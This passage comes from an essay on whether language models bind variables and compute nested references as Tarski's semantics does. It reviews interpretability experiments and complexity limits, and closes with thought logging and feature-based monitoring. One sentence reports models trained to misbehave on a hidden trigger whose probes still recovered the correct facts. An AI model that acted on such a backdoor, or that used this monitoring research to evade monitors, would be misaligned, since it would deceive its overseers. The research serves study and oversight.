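3. Also in the middle layers, heads at the last word, "the", copy the record from the final mention of Box 1.
4. In the later layers, other heads at the last word use the record to find "watch" and make it a more probable answer.

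The first three steps mainly carry a position in a list, not the word "watch". That position can still count as an assignment, since Tarski's sequences also matched objects to variables by position.

In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position encoding so that the vectors for the two names appeared to have swapped places in the text, and the answers hardly changed. This result is compatible with the earlier finding if the tag records the order in which the model originally read the pairs, because the tag then moves with the vector.

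### Four boxes and one swap

Position in a list is only one cue a model could use to find a value. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish three possibilities. Their method needs more than two pairs, so suppose that box A holds an apple, box B a banana, box C a cherry and box D a date. When asked what is in box D, the model answers "date".

The researcher also runs the model on a second prompt, which lists the boxes in a different order: box B holds the apple, box A the cherry, box C the banana and box D the date. It asks what is in box A, and the answer is "cherry". The researcher copies the vector at the last word of this prompt, from just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer, and puts it in the same place in the first run. The rest of the first run, including the vectors for the four boxes and their contents, is left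 unchanged. The model's answer now depends on what information the copied vector contained.

| What the vector carries | How the model uses it in the first prompt | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The place of the pair, "second" (positional) | Finds the second item in the list | Banana |
| The box in the question, "box A" (lexical) | Finds the item paired with box A | Apple |
| A pointer to the answer, "cherry" (reflexive) | Finds the word "cherry" | Cherry |
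| Nothing that affects retrieval | Answers the original question | Date |

Transformers of this kind sometimes can't retrieve the answer directly and need a pointer to it, because a token can't attend to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't record what Tim loves, because "tea" comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't find "Tim" by matching "tea" against that vector. It first has to use "tea" to get a pointer to "Tim", then follow the pointer.

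The answer "cherry" is ambiguous, however, because the copied vector might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by changing the second prompt so that its answer was a word absent from the first, as if box A had held a fig. A pointer to "fig" would have nothing to point to in the first prompt, whereas a vector containing the answer would make the model output "fig". In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, copying a vector from just before retrieval did not produce the absent word, but copying one from the next layer did.

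The main experiment covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two did all ten. In lists of 20 pairs, a pair's position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many of its other answers were items from nearby positions. The model relied more on the word in the question when the answer came last in its group, and more on the pointer when the answer came first.

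To check whether these three sources were enough to explain the answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each item i in the list a score:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r].

The place picks out item p, the word in the question picks out l, and the pointer picks out r. N is a bell curve centred on p, and each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weight w₁ is the same throughout the list, while w₂ depends on l, w₃ on r, and the curve's width σ on p. For Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 is a perfect match. A rule that used only the exact place scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all the items as equally likely.

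An assignment gives each variable exactly one value, which doesn't depend on how many other variables there are. These models instead add up evidence for several candidates, and some of that evidence becomes less precise as the list grows. Long texts make this worse. With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the pairs, Gemma-2-2B had almost no information about place for the first half of the list, apart from the first pair, and the word in the question also had less influence. So the models approximate an assignment well when there are few variables or when the relevant one is near either end of the list.

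Models that answer questions about images also find a place before a value. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of one. They then replaced the vector at the last word with the one from a run with different colours and a different question. Replacing it at any layer up to 19 did not change the answer. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour in the original image at the place the other question asked about. From layer 23, it named the colour from the other image. At layers 20 to 22, therefore, the vector specified a place regardless of the colours in the image, much like a variable that has not yet received its value.

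### Changing one value at a time

Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether one value can change alone. They replaced the vector for the first country with a vector for a different country, taken from another text. The model then favoured the new country's capital when asked about the first person, and gave the same answer as before when asked about the second. So, at least with two people, one value can change without affecting the other, as an assignment requires. The researchers held the other vectors fixed, so the result shows how the model uses its record of which country goes with which person, but not whether it would build a correct record itself after a change described in words.

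Tang and colleagues studied such changes using prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then give instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them, or move them between boxes. CodeLlama-13B processes an instruction to put a new object into a box much as it processes the original description. It uses partly different attention heads for the two, but passes on the object's place in the same part of the vector space.

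Removal works differently. If the prompt says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model marks the jar itself as removed, regardless of the box, when it should instead stop connecting the jar with that box. Tang and colleagues found information about the removal at both the word for the object and the number of the box. Erasing it at the object made the model mention the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number did not.

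In the usual test, each object is in only one box, so a model that removes the object from every box still gets the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of prompt, with 300 examples of each, for which such a model would get the wrong answer. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
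| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The prompt about the hat is a doubtful test, since a reader might take "Box 0" for a mistake and remove the hat from Box 3. The prompt about the pills is a better test. Its instruction concerns only Box 0, yet the contents of Box 3 change too, which can't happen when two assignments differ in a single variable. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark in the failed cases, the model mentioned the second pill in about three-quarters of them, so the mark seems to cause most of these errors.

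Llama-3.1-70B made fewer mistakes on all three prompts, and hardly any with the peach. Both are open models from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models are available now, so current models may not treat removal this way. The experiment still shows that a model can pass the standard test for tracking boxes without keeping a separate record for each box.

### Whether the link depends on the words

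If a tag is a general device for linking two things, a tag that links a colour to a shape should also link a person to a country. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by replacing the tags in texts about three people and their countries with tags estimated from the same task or from others. The model answered correctly 88% of the time with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from texts about people and their favourite fruit, and 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31%, close to the one-third expected from guessing.

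Much of the mechanism is therefore independent of the subject, but not all of it, and some tasks don't use it. In a multiple-choice task, the model Tulu-13B had to link letters to the answers "Positive" and "Negative". Two prompts listed the same answers in the same order but with the letters exchanged. Copying the vectors at the end of an answer from one prompt to the other was almost enough to switch which letter the model gave. If the model used tags, this would have had no effect, because each vector would contain only the answer and its tag, which were the same in both prompts. The vectors must have included the letter, so one could not replace the answer in such a vector and keep the link.

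In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated what makes a network learn general tags. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The sequences used arbitrary symbols in new pairings, so the networks could not succeed by memorising which symbols go together.

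The researchers averaged the vectors at the final word over many sequences that asked about the first pair, and did the same for the second pair. In a new sequence, they subtracted one average from the vector at the final word and added the other. They counted a "flip" if the network switched to the attribute from the other pair. They estimated the averages with half of the names and tested them with the other half. This safeguard is useful because Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible method of reading a network can succeed on familiar names and fail on new ones.

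A transformer trained on varied sequences flipped in 100% of trials. The flip rate fell to 44% when each symbol served only as a name or only as an attribute during training and the two groups swapped roles in the test. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five symbols and close to 100% with all the larger vocabularies. A network without attention also reached 100%, but it needed the whole sequence as a single input. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than the design of the network.

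This helps explain why a link might become independent of the words it connects. If the words are predictable enough, a network can rely on them and has less need for a general device. But the experiment gives little evidence about which device the networks learned. With two pairs, "the first pair" and "the pair whose name is in the question" always lead to the same answer, so these flips can't separate retrieval by place from retrieval by name, whereas the four boxes can. The networks were also far smaller than commercial language models, and Li and Webb trained them only on this kind of task.

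### Whether later expressions can use the link

In logic, once "x" stands for Amber, we can use that value in every expression that contains "x", including new ones. A language model might instead have a record of the value that it can use to answer only one kind of question.

Feng and Steinhardt tested LLaMA-65B on a harder question. In the text, Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and Ryan in the capital of Scotland. The question adds that the person in Paris likes tan, the person in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. To answer, the model has to connect Elizabeth to France, France to Paris and Paris to tan. Without intervention, it was right in 73% to 79% of cases, depending on the person. After the researchers swapped the tags of either the names or the countries, accuracy fell to between 24% and 28%. The scoring compares only the two people's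 colours, so the model gave the other person's colour in roughly three-quarters of cases. The altered link therefore affected the later steps as a genuine link would.

A model can also use the same record to answer different questions about a text. In another experiment, each sentence linked a name, a country and a hobby, such as Carol, Italy and the arts. When the researchers asked for each of the three in turn, exchanging tags reversed the answers almost every time.

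A model that can use a link doesn't always use it. The 2024 work on propositional probes covered three situations in which models give answers that conflict with the text: when the prompt contains misleading instructions, when someone has trained the model to misbehave in response to a trigger, and when the answer reflects a gender stereotype. In all three, the probes still recovered the correct propositions from the activations. The model had apparently linked the right person to the right occupation, but something else determined what it wrote. This can't happen with an assignment in a formal language, because the clauses for longer expressions take the values of variables only from the assignment.

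A programmer can also give one variable the value of another, as in "a = 7, b = a, c = b". To find the value of c, a network has to look up c, then b, then a. Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on such chains in *How do transformers learn variable binding in symbolic programs?* (2025). This task tests reuse more strictly than asking for a city does, because the result of one lookup has to serve as the variable in the next. It is also closer to logic, because its variables have no meaning apart from the values the program gives them.

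### Whether anything does the work of "for all x"

The questions in the experiments so far each concern one person, box or object. In Tarski's terms, the experiments test whether a network has an assignment of values to variables. A single assignment is not enough to evaluate a "for all x" statement, because its truth depends on every value "x" could take while the other variables keep theirs. I know of no experiment that has identified a mechanism for this inside a language model, though two of the studies above address closely related questions.

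In Li and Webb's main task, a network had to infer a general rule from an example and apply it to another sequence. After "cup key key", it had to continue "map pen" with "pen", because the example repeats its second word. After "cup key cup", it had to continue with "map". When Li and Webb swapped the average vectors for the two rules, networks trained on varied data switched to the other rule in nearly all trials, whatever the words were.

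A network that can complete a pattern for words it has never seen together has something like a rule with variables. But applying a rule to any given words is different from determining whether a claim is true of everything. A network could complete each of twenty sequences correctly and still be unable to determine whether all twenty follow the same rule.

The result also shows why correct answers are weak evidence that a network has the general mechanism. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols and two rules, only 5% of the exchanges worked when networks reached 95% accuracy. With ten rules, 95% of the exchanges worked at that accuracy. Some of the networks with few symbols did develop the general mechanism, but long after they had learned to give the right answers.

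Tang and colleagues tested whether the model represents the contents of all the boxes at once. They trained probes on the vector at the last word of the prompt to predict which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the prompt, accuracy stayed below 30% in CodeLlama-13B, where chance was about 12%. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box named in the question reached nearly 90%, where chance was about 50%. The model seems to collect a box's contents when the question names that box, rather than keep a record of every box at the last word.

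The model might still be able to consider every box if a question required it. No question in the experiment did, and the probes could detect only information that a linear classifier can read. A transformer doesn't need a complete table to judge whether every box holds a fruit, because attention gives it access to all the earlier words at once. One head could search for an object that isn't a fruit, and the model could answer "no" if the head found one. For a finite list of boxes, this gives the same result as Tarski's clause. A head that averaged over the boxes would be less reliable, because the average for nineteen fruits and a hammer is close to the average for twenty fruits.

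That question would be a poor test of variables because a model could answer it without tracking which object is in which box. A better question would use the variable twice. Suppose that box A is red and holds an apple, and box B is blue and holds a hammer, so "Every box that holds a fruit is red" is true. If a researcher swapped the tags of the two colours, the model would represent box A as blue and should judge the sentence false. A model that only checked which words occur in the text would give the same answer both times. Feng and Steinhardt's method already works on sentences that link three things, so the experiment looks feasible with two boxes. Longer lists would show whether the model detects a single exception wherever it occurs.

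A model that passed this test would still be doing only a small part of what Tarski's clause does. For "everyone tall has a tall friend", it would have to apply "friend" to each value of "x" and check the height of the resulting person. For a sentence with two quantifiers, it would have to hold one variable fixed while it went through the values of the other. In arithmetic, "for all x" covers infinitely many numbers, most of which no prompt will ever mention, so searching the text for an exception could not be enough.

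## Whether language models work out nested descriptions

Nested terms such as friend(parent(amber)) are easier to test than quantifiers, because a researcher can make them as long as necessary and Tarski's clause for function symbols always determines the right answer. The Personal Relation Task uses English versions of these terms. The researcher invents a few people, decides at random who is whose friend, enemy, parent and child, and asks whom a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend" refers to. Because the relations are random, there is no pattern to exploit, so a system that is reliably right about new phrases must be finding Amber's parent and then that person's friend, or doing something equivalent.

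### Recurrent networks and word order

In *On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models*, Paperno (2022) gave the task to three kinds of recurrent network: a simple one, the LSTM and the GRU. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time, updating a single state. Each universe had four people, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Paperno trained the networks on all the names, all the phrases with one relation and most of the longer phrases, then tested them on longer phrases he had held back. The simple network was less accurate than the other two, whose average results are in the table.

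| Relations in the test phrases | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann's child's friend" | 94% | 92% | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| "The friend of the child of Ann" | 9% | 35% | 16% | 30% | 17% |
| "Ann's child's friend", without starting from short phrases | 34% | 25% | 29% | 30% | 28% |

The networks learned the task only when the name came first and training began with short phrases.

When a network reads "Amber's friend's enemy", it only has to keep track of one person at a time. In the four-person structure from earlier sections, it would go from Amber to Christina to Bryan. In "the enemy of the friend of Amber", the name comes last, so before the network reaches the name, its state has to represent a function that maps any person to their friend's enemy, much as enemy(friend(x)) does in logic. Paperno points out that four people allow 4⁴, or 256, functions from people to people,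 and a network is unlikely to see all of them in training.

Networks trained on this word order learned little besides the names. They tended to ignore the beginning of a phrase, so they gave "the friend of the enemy of Ann" the same referent as "the enemy of Ann". If nobody is their own friend, that answer is always wrong, which may be why accuracy with two relations was well below chance. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017) had already found that GRUs do much worse on nested arithmetic when the brackets nest to the right. A network designed to combine the numbers in the order set by the brackets was affected more by the depth of the nesting than by its direction.

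A learner that already had Tarski's clause for function symbols would need no examples of nesting. If "Ann's child" refers to Donna and "Donna's enemy" refers to Bill, then "Ann's child's enemy" refers to Bill. Paperno's LSTMs had zero accuracy on phrases with two relations when training included none of those phrases, 61% when it included a fifth of them, and 98% when it included four-fifths. *Limitations in learning an interpreted language with recurrent models* (Paperno, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reports training an LSTM 1,000 times without nested examples. Only five of the resulting networks got even one or two test phrases right.

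With enough examples, however, the networks could handle phrases longer than any they were trained on. After training on phrases with at most two relations, GRUs were 96% accurate on phrases with six, and LSTMs were 77% accurate. So a recurrent network can learn to apply relations repeatedly, though only in one direction and only after training on many examples.

### Five language models and 32 people

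Evelo and colleagues used a larger version of the task, with six people, to test five language models from 2024 and 2025. They asked for two kinds of answer to questions such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?": the person the phrase refers to, and the formula friend(parent(amber)), which they treat as a representation of the phrase's sense. In half the questions, they replaced the words in the answer with arbitrary symbols, so the formula became x(k(h)) and the person's name became a letter such as q.

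Each model answered 1,280 questions, which used phrases with two to five relations in both word orders. The prompt listed all the relations and included a step-by-step example, with an instruction to use the same format. The researchers also recruited 40 people online and analysed the answers of the 32 who made no mistakes on four simple control questions. They tested people only on phrases with two relations because they lacked the money to test more.

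Overall, the models wrote the correct formula 95.0% of the time and named the correct person 79.8% of the time. People, by contrast, were better at naming the person (82.8%) than at writing the formula (71.1%). The table breaks these results down, averaging over the five models and both word orders.

| Answer | People, 2 relations | Models, 2 relations | Models, 3 | Models, 4 | Models, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
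| Person, in English | 84.4% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Person, in symbols | 81.3% | 84.0% | 66.8% | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| Formula, in English | 89.1% | 97.8% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Formula, in symbols | 53.1% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |

The models' average accuracy over all four kinds of answer fell from 93.0% with two relations to 82.4% with five. Most of that decline came from naming people in symbols, where their overall accuracy was 66.1%. In English they named the right person 93.5% of the time, almost as often as they wrote the right formula. Humans also had difficulty in only one condition, writing formulas in symbols.

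The "opposite strengths" that Evelo and colleagues describe come from comparing each group's results across different kinds of answer. On phrases of the same length, the models did better than people at every kind of answer. The format of the experiment may also have widened the gap between people's results, because they chose the person from a menu but had to type the formula.

Word order made no consistent difference to the models. This fits the explanation of why the recurrent networks failed, because a transformer can attend to "Amber" at the end of a phrase and work backwards.

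The formula questions are weaker evidence about semantics than the naming questions. The philosopher Ryan Nefdt warns that some tests of compositionality use nonsense words or ungrammatical strings, although compositionality is a principle about meaning, and a system can combine strings without representing what they mean. His warning also applies to the English formula questions, because a model can turn "Amber's parent's friend" into friend(parent(amber)) by rearranging the words, without using the list of relations. The correct name depends on that list, so the naming questions test whether the referent of the whole follows from the referents of the parts. They can't show that any state of the model refers to a person, however, since the people exist only as names in the prompt.

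### Missing grounding or more steps

Evelo and colleagues think the models are worse at naming because they lack referential grounding. People learn what words refer to by interacting with things, whereas models learn from text and are good at tasks that resemble translation. The researchers connect this with Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning.

Missing grounding explains these results poorly. The people in the task are invented, so "Christina" is no better grounded than "q", yet the models could usually find the right person when the answer was a name. A lack of grounding also doesn't explain why naming gets so much harder as the phrase gets longer.

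A simpler explanation is that naming in symbols requires more steps, each depending on the last. A model can write a formula by translating each word separately, but to name a person, it must find Amber's parent before it can look up the parent's friend. Symbols add steps because the list gives Amber's enemy as a letter such as s, and the model must work out that s stands for Dana before it can look up Dana's friend.

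Qwen2.5-32B shows the pattern most clearly. When asked for the answer in symbols, it wrote the correct formula for 96% of phrases with five relations but named the correct person for only 25%. In English, it named the correct person for 89% of these phrases, so it evidently could parse them and use the list.

Extra steps may still not explain all the errors. When the phrases were written in symbols, Qwen named the right person for 87.5% of those with two relations. If it had made independent errors at a constant rate per relation, it would have scored about 72% with five. Something else must have gone wrong on longer phrases, perhaps because the model lost track of its position among the symbols. A researcher could separate these explanations by writing the whole list in symbols, so that "the friend of s" has its own entry and no step requires translation. If accuracy recovered, the translations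 would be the cause, but if it stayed low, the unfamiliar symbols would be a more likely cause.

The best evidence against the grounding explanation comes from a "reasoning" version of Qwen, which has further training in working through problems at length. It named the right person in 90% of all naming questions, compared with 70% for the original, while its score for formulas fell from 95% to 93%. The further training gave the model no contact with the people in the questions, so the improvement in naming can't have come from better grounding.

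This is only one pair of models, and Evelo and colleagues found the broader comparison inconclusive. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored highest of the five. The researchers also ran each question only once and tried only one prompt format. All five models are well behind current ones, so the scores are better evidence of where errors arise than of what models can do now.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

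The models in this experiment could write down each step. If a model has to answer without writing down steps, its computation passes through a fixed number of layers, however long the phrase is.

Complexity theorists study this limit by comparing a transformer to a circuit of simple gates, such as "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which is on when most of its inputs are. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when, as the input gets longer, their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's 2023 result that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass if its number of layers is fixed and the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's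 length.

Evaluating nested formulas seems to require more than this. We can evaluate a formula such as ¬(1 ∧ 0), where 1 stands for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, by applying Tarski's clauses for "not" and "and" repeatedly. Evaluating such formulas is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Theorists commonly assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, no fixed number of layers is enough to evaluate every formula.

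*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) extends this conclusion to arithmetic. It translates "not F" as 1 − F and "F and G" as F × G, so ¬(1 ∧ 0) becomes 1 − (1 × 0), which is 1. A network that could evaluate every arithmetic expression could then evaluate every logical formula. So, for any number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, there is an expression length at which no such transformer evaluates every expression correctly.

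A chain of relations has a simpler shape than a formula, and a network can work through it in fewer rounds by combining relations before applying them to anyone. It could combine eight relations into four pairs, the pairs into two groups of four, and then the two groups into one. This takes three rounds instead of eight, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the phrase. A theorem by the computer scientist David Barrington implies that chains over just five people can be as hard as anything in NC¹, if the relations rearrange the people in suitable ways.

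Models may take shortcuts of this sort. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* describes an experiment like a shell game, in which models predicted where an object would end up after a series of moves. They used mathematical shortcuts instead of following each move. A network that worked this way could find the referent of a long phrase without representing some of the intermediate people.

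*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that a transformer can answer questions shaped like a balanced tree if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the question's size. No fixed number of layers is enough, assuming again that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the width of a fixed-depth transformer would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial to provide what slightly more depth does. A long list of relations in the prompt may be a problem in itself, since *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives similar evidence that transformers of limited depth can't always tell whether two points in a network of links are connected.

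All these results are about inputs of unlimited length, and a model fails by their standard if it gets a single case wrong. So they don't imply that a model with dozens of layers will fail on five relations. But the limit does seem to matter in practice. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models fail on some questions if they have fewer than a minimum number of layers.

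### Written steps as recursion

Every word a model writes becomes part of its input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next word. Writing out the steps therefore lets computation grow with the length of the phrase. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* reports that the model remains within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The format that Evelo and colleagues used has at least one line for each relation, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the phrase.

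Written steps also let a model reuse what it has learned. In friend(friend(bryan)), Tarski's clause applies the same function twice. A transformer that answers without writing steps can't do that directly, because each layer has its own weights and runs only once. It needs one way of looking up friends in its earlier layers and another in its later ones. If it first writes "the friend of Bryan = Dana", it can look up Dana's friend with the same weights it used for Bryan's. It then only has to look up one relation reliably and continue from the last result, which is close to what the recursive clause prescribes.

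The replacement test from causal abstraction is also easier to apply to written steps than to activations. When a model working out enemy(friend(amber)) writes "the friend of Amber = Christina", a researcher can change "Christina" to "Dana" and check whether the final answer becomes Dana's enemy.

### Two-step questions answered at once

Researchers have studied shorter chains to find out what happens when a model doesn't write out the steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". In logical notation, the description is capital(state(dallas)), and its intermediate referent, Texas, does not appear in the prompt.

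The researchers built a simplified copy of the model, replacing the neurons in its perceptrons with 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, and traced how the features affected one another. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

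They then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is expected if the model follows a recursive rule, because the second step should apply to whichever state the first step produces.

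However, the rule may not be fully general. For some replacements that were not US states, the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps. Their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. The Dallas case therefore shows that a model can work through an intermediate referent, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

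Shortcuts are a general problem for such tests, since a model may connect Dallas with Austin simply because the two names often occur together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) guards against shortcuts by training models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on made-up facts. Without writing any steps, the models failed to combine two made-up facts, but they could combine a made-up fact with a real one.

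The mixed result shows that these models could sometimes take two steps without writing out the intermediate one, but they lacked a rule that works for any two facts they can recall separately. One possible reason is the order of the layers. If Texas becomes available only in a middle layer, the model can use it only if a later layer can retrieve its capital. A model may be able to retrieve a real fact at several depths if it appeared in many contexts during training, but a newly learned fact at only a few.

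Other studies have found the intermediate referent in models, but not that models always use it. *Opening the Black Box* describes work in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the intermediate entity but often did not use it in the second step. In a model trained for *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the intermediate entity was strongly present by layer 5, just before the second step began.

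Models can also infer the relations themselves from examples. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B pairs of a city and its country's capital, such as "Lausanne, Bern", without naming the country. To give the right capital after "Oshawa", the model has to get from Oshawa to Canada and from Canada to Ottawa. The study found evidence that the model infers the country first, and that a small number of attention heads do this.

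A missing intermediate state would not show that a model has memorised its answers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that a model might instead represent the two relations as one, as English does with "grandparent". It could go straight from Amber to her parent's parent. The model would pick out the right person and could apply the combined relation to new people, but it would need some way to form new combinations of relations.

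### Program states

A computer program is also a nested description. The state after "move, turn right" is the result of applying "turn right" to the result of applying "move" to the starting state. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tests whether a network represents these intermediate states.

Researchers trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program came after five examples of the grid before and after it ran, and the training data never showed the states in between. The trained network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples. The researchers trained probes on the network's vectors after each command to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle.

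A probe could succeed even if the vectors recorded only the starting grid and the list of commands, because the probe might learn to run the program. Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the commands mean, recalculated where the robot would be, and trained new probes to read those states from the same vectors. If the vectors recorded only the starting grid and the commands, probes should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. The table gives the average accuracy over the three properties.

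| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | Commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did best with the original meanings, so the vectors seem to contain something about what the commands do. But neither control is ideal. After the reassignment, four of the five commands turn the robot, rather than two of the five, so its direction may just be harder to work out. Exchanging left and right keeps the difficulty about the same, but a probe can then find the new position by mirroring the old one, so the drop in performance would be small even if the network represented the robot's true position.

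The programs were also simple, with at most ten commands in the training data and no loops or conditions. The network processed the commands in the order they take effect, which also suited Paperno's recurrent networks.

The result has not carried over clearly to ordinary code. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether probes could find a variable's final value in four code models reading real Python programs. For three of the models, the probe did about three times as well as picking at random from all possible values, but no better than picking at random from the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. Jin and Rinard's probes are less likely to have relied on visible values, because the intermediate states in their experiment never appeared in the text. However, Jin and Rinard did not alter the robot's position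 in the network's activations and check whether the next command changed, so their results don't show that the network uses the states their probes could read.

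## Whether compositional reference can be demanded of a network

Jin and Rinard chose three properties of the robot and trained probes for each, but someone who wants to know what a model believes or is trying to do can't list the possibilities in advance. This leads to an argument that interpreting a network requires a recursive semantics. A model may believe or aim at indefinitely many things, and specifying what each belief or aim represents means giving the condition under which it would be true. Since we can write only finitely many rules, the interpretation needs rules that apply to their own results, as Tarski's do.

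### Finite rules for an unlimited language

Davidson made a similar argument about human languages in 1965. If no finite set of rules fixed what the sentences of a language mean, then however many sentences a learner had mastered, there would be others whose meanings the learner could not work out. *Compositionality in Davidson's Early Work* (Pagin, 2019) explains that Davidson explicitly assumed that people don't suddenly start to intuit meanings without any rule, that each new word or rule takes some time to learn, and that people die.

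He used the argument to reject several theories of meaning, including theories of quotation. If a word in quotation marks were a simple name, like "Amber", there would be as many simple names as there are strings to quote, and nobody could learn them all.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the argument from learners to interpreters. This version matters for networks because the people who interpret a network can state only finitely many rules, whatever the network has learned.

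Pagin finds two gaps in the argument as a proof that languages are compositional. One is that it assumes speakers understand infinitely many sentences with different meanings, which nobody could observe. This gap may not matter much, since the philosopher Richard Grandy pointed out that a huge finite number might be enough. The same is true of networks, since a network that stores its numbers with limited precision and reads texts of limited length has only finitely many possible states, but far too many to list.

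The other, more serious gap is that a semantics can be computable without being compositional, as in Schiffer's account of how speakers understand new sentences. Suppose engineers train a second network to produce an English sentence for each state of a model's activations. This network would be a finite procedure and might cover states nobody had anticipated, without using any rule about the parts of those states. But people would have no rule for checking whether its sentence for a new state was correct. The argument from finite rules is therefore strongest when people want to check an interpretation and not just receive one.

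### Logging a model's beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes that researchers try to recover a network's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as believing or wanting, directed at a proposition such as that it is raining. He argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of propositions isn't enough either, since believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as one's goal.

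His long-term aim is "thought logging", which would record a model's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. A logging system would need the facts about the network's computation and relevant facts about its surroundings. It would also need a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another, and nobody yet has a complete one.

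A full log of attitudes may be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Paris is in France, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active, or the most important ones, or letting people search for those that interest them. Each log would then be finite, but the method would still have to cover an unlimited range of attitudes, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will appear.

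Ordinary probes can't do this, because each proposition needs its own probe. With 100 people and 100 countries, there are 10,000 propositions about who lives where. The propositional probes from the binding experiments avoid this problem by identifying the parts of propositions separately and then assembling them.

However, Chalmers does not require a language of thought, an inner system of symbols that combine like words. The entries in his log can be English sentences, whose meanings English already determines. He needs a general method for getting from a network's states to such sentences, but the states themselves could have some other structure.

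### When one property is enough

Many uses of interpretability require much less than a log. A company that wants a warning whenever its model writes insecure code needs a detector for insecure code, and it doesn't have to know what else the model represents. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a separate network to describe the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet using 34 million features, only about 100 of which are active at a time. One feature seems to mark unsafe code.

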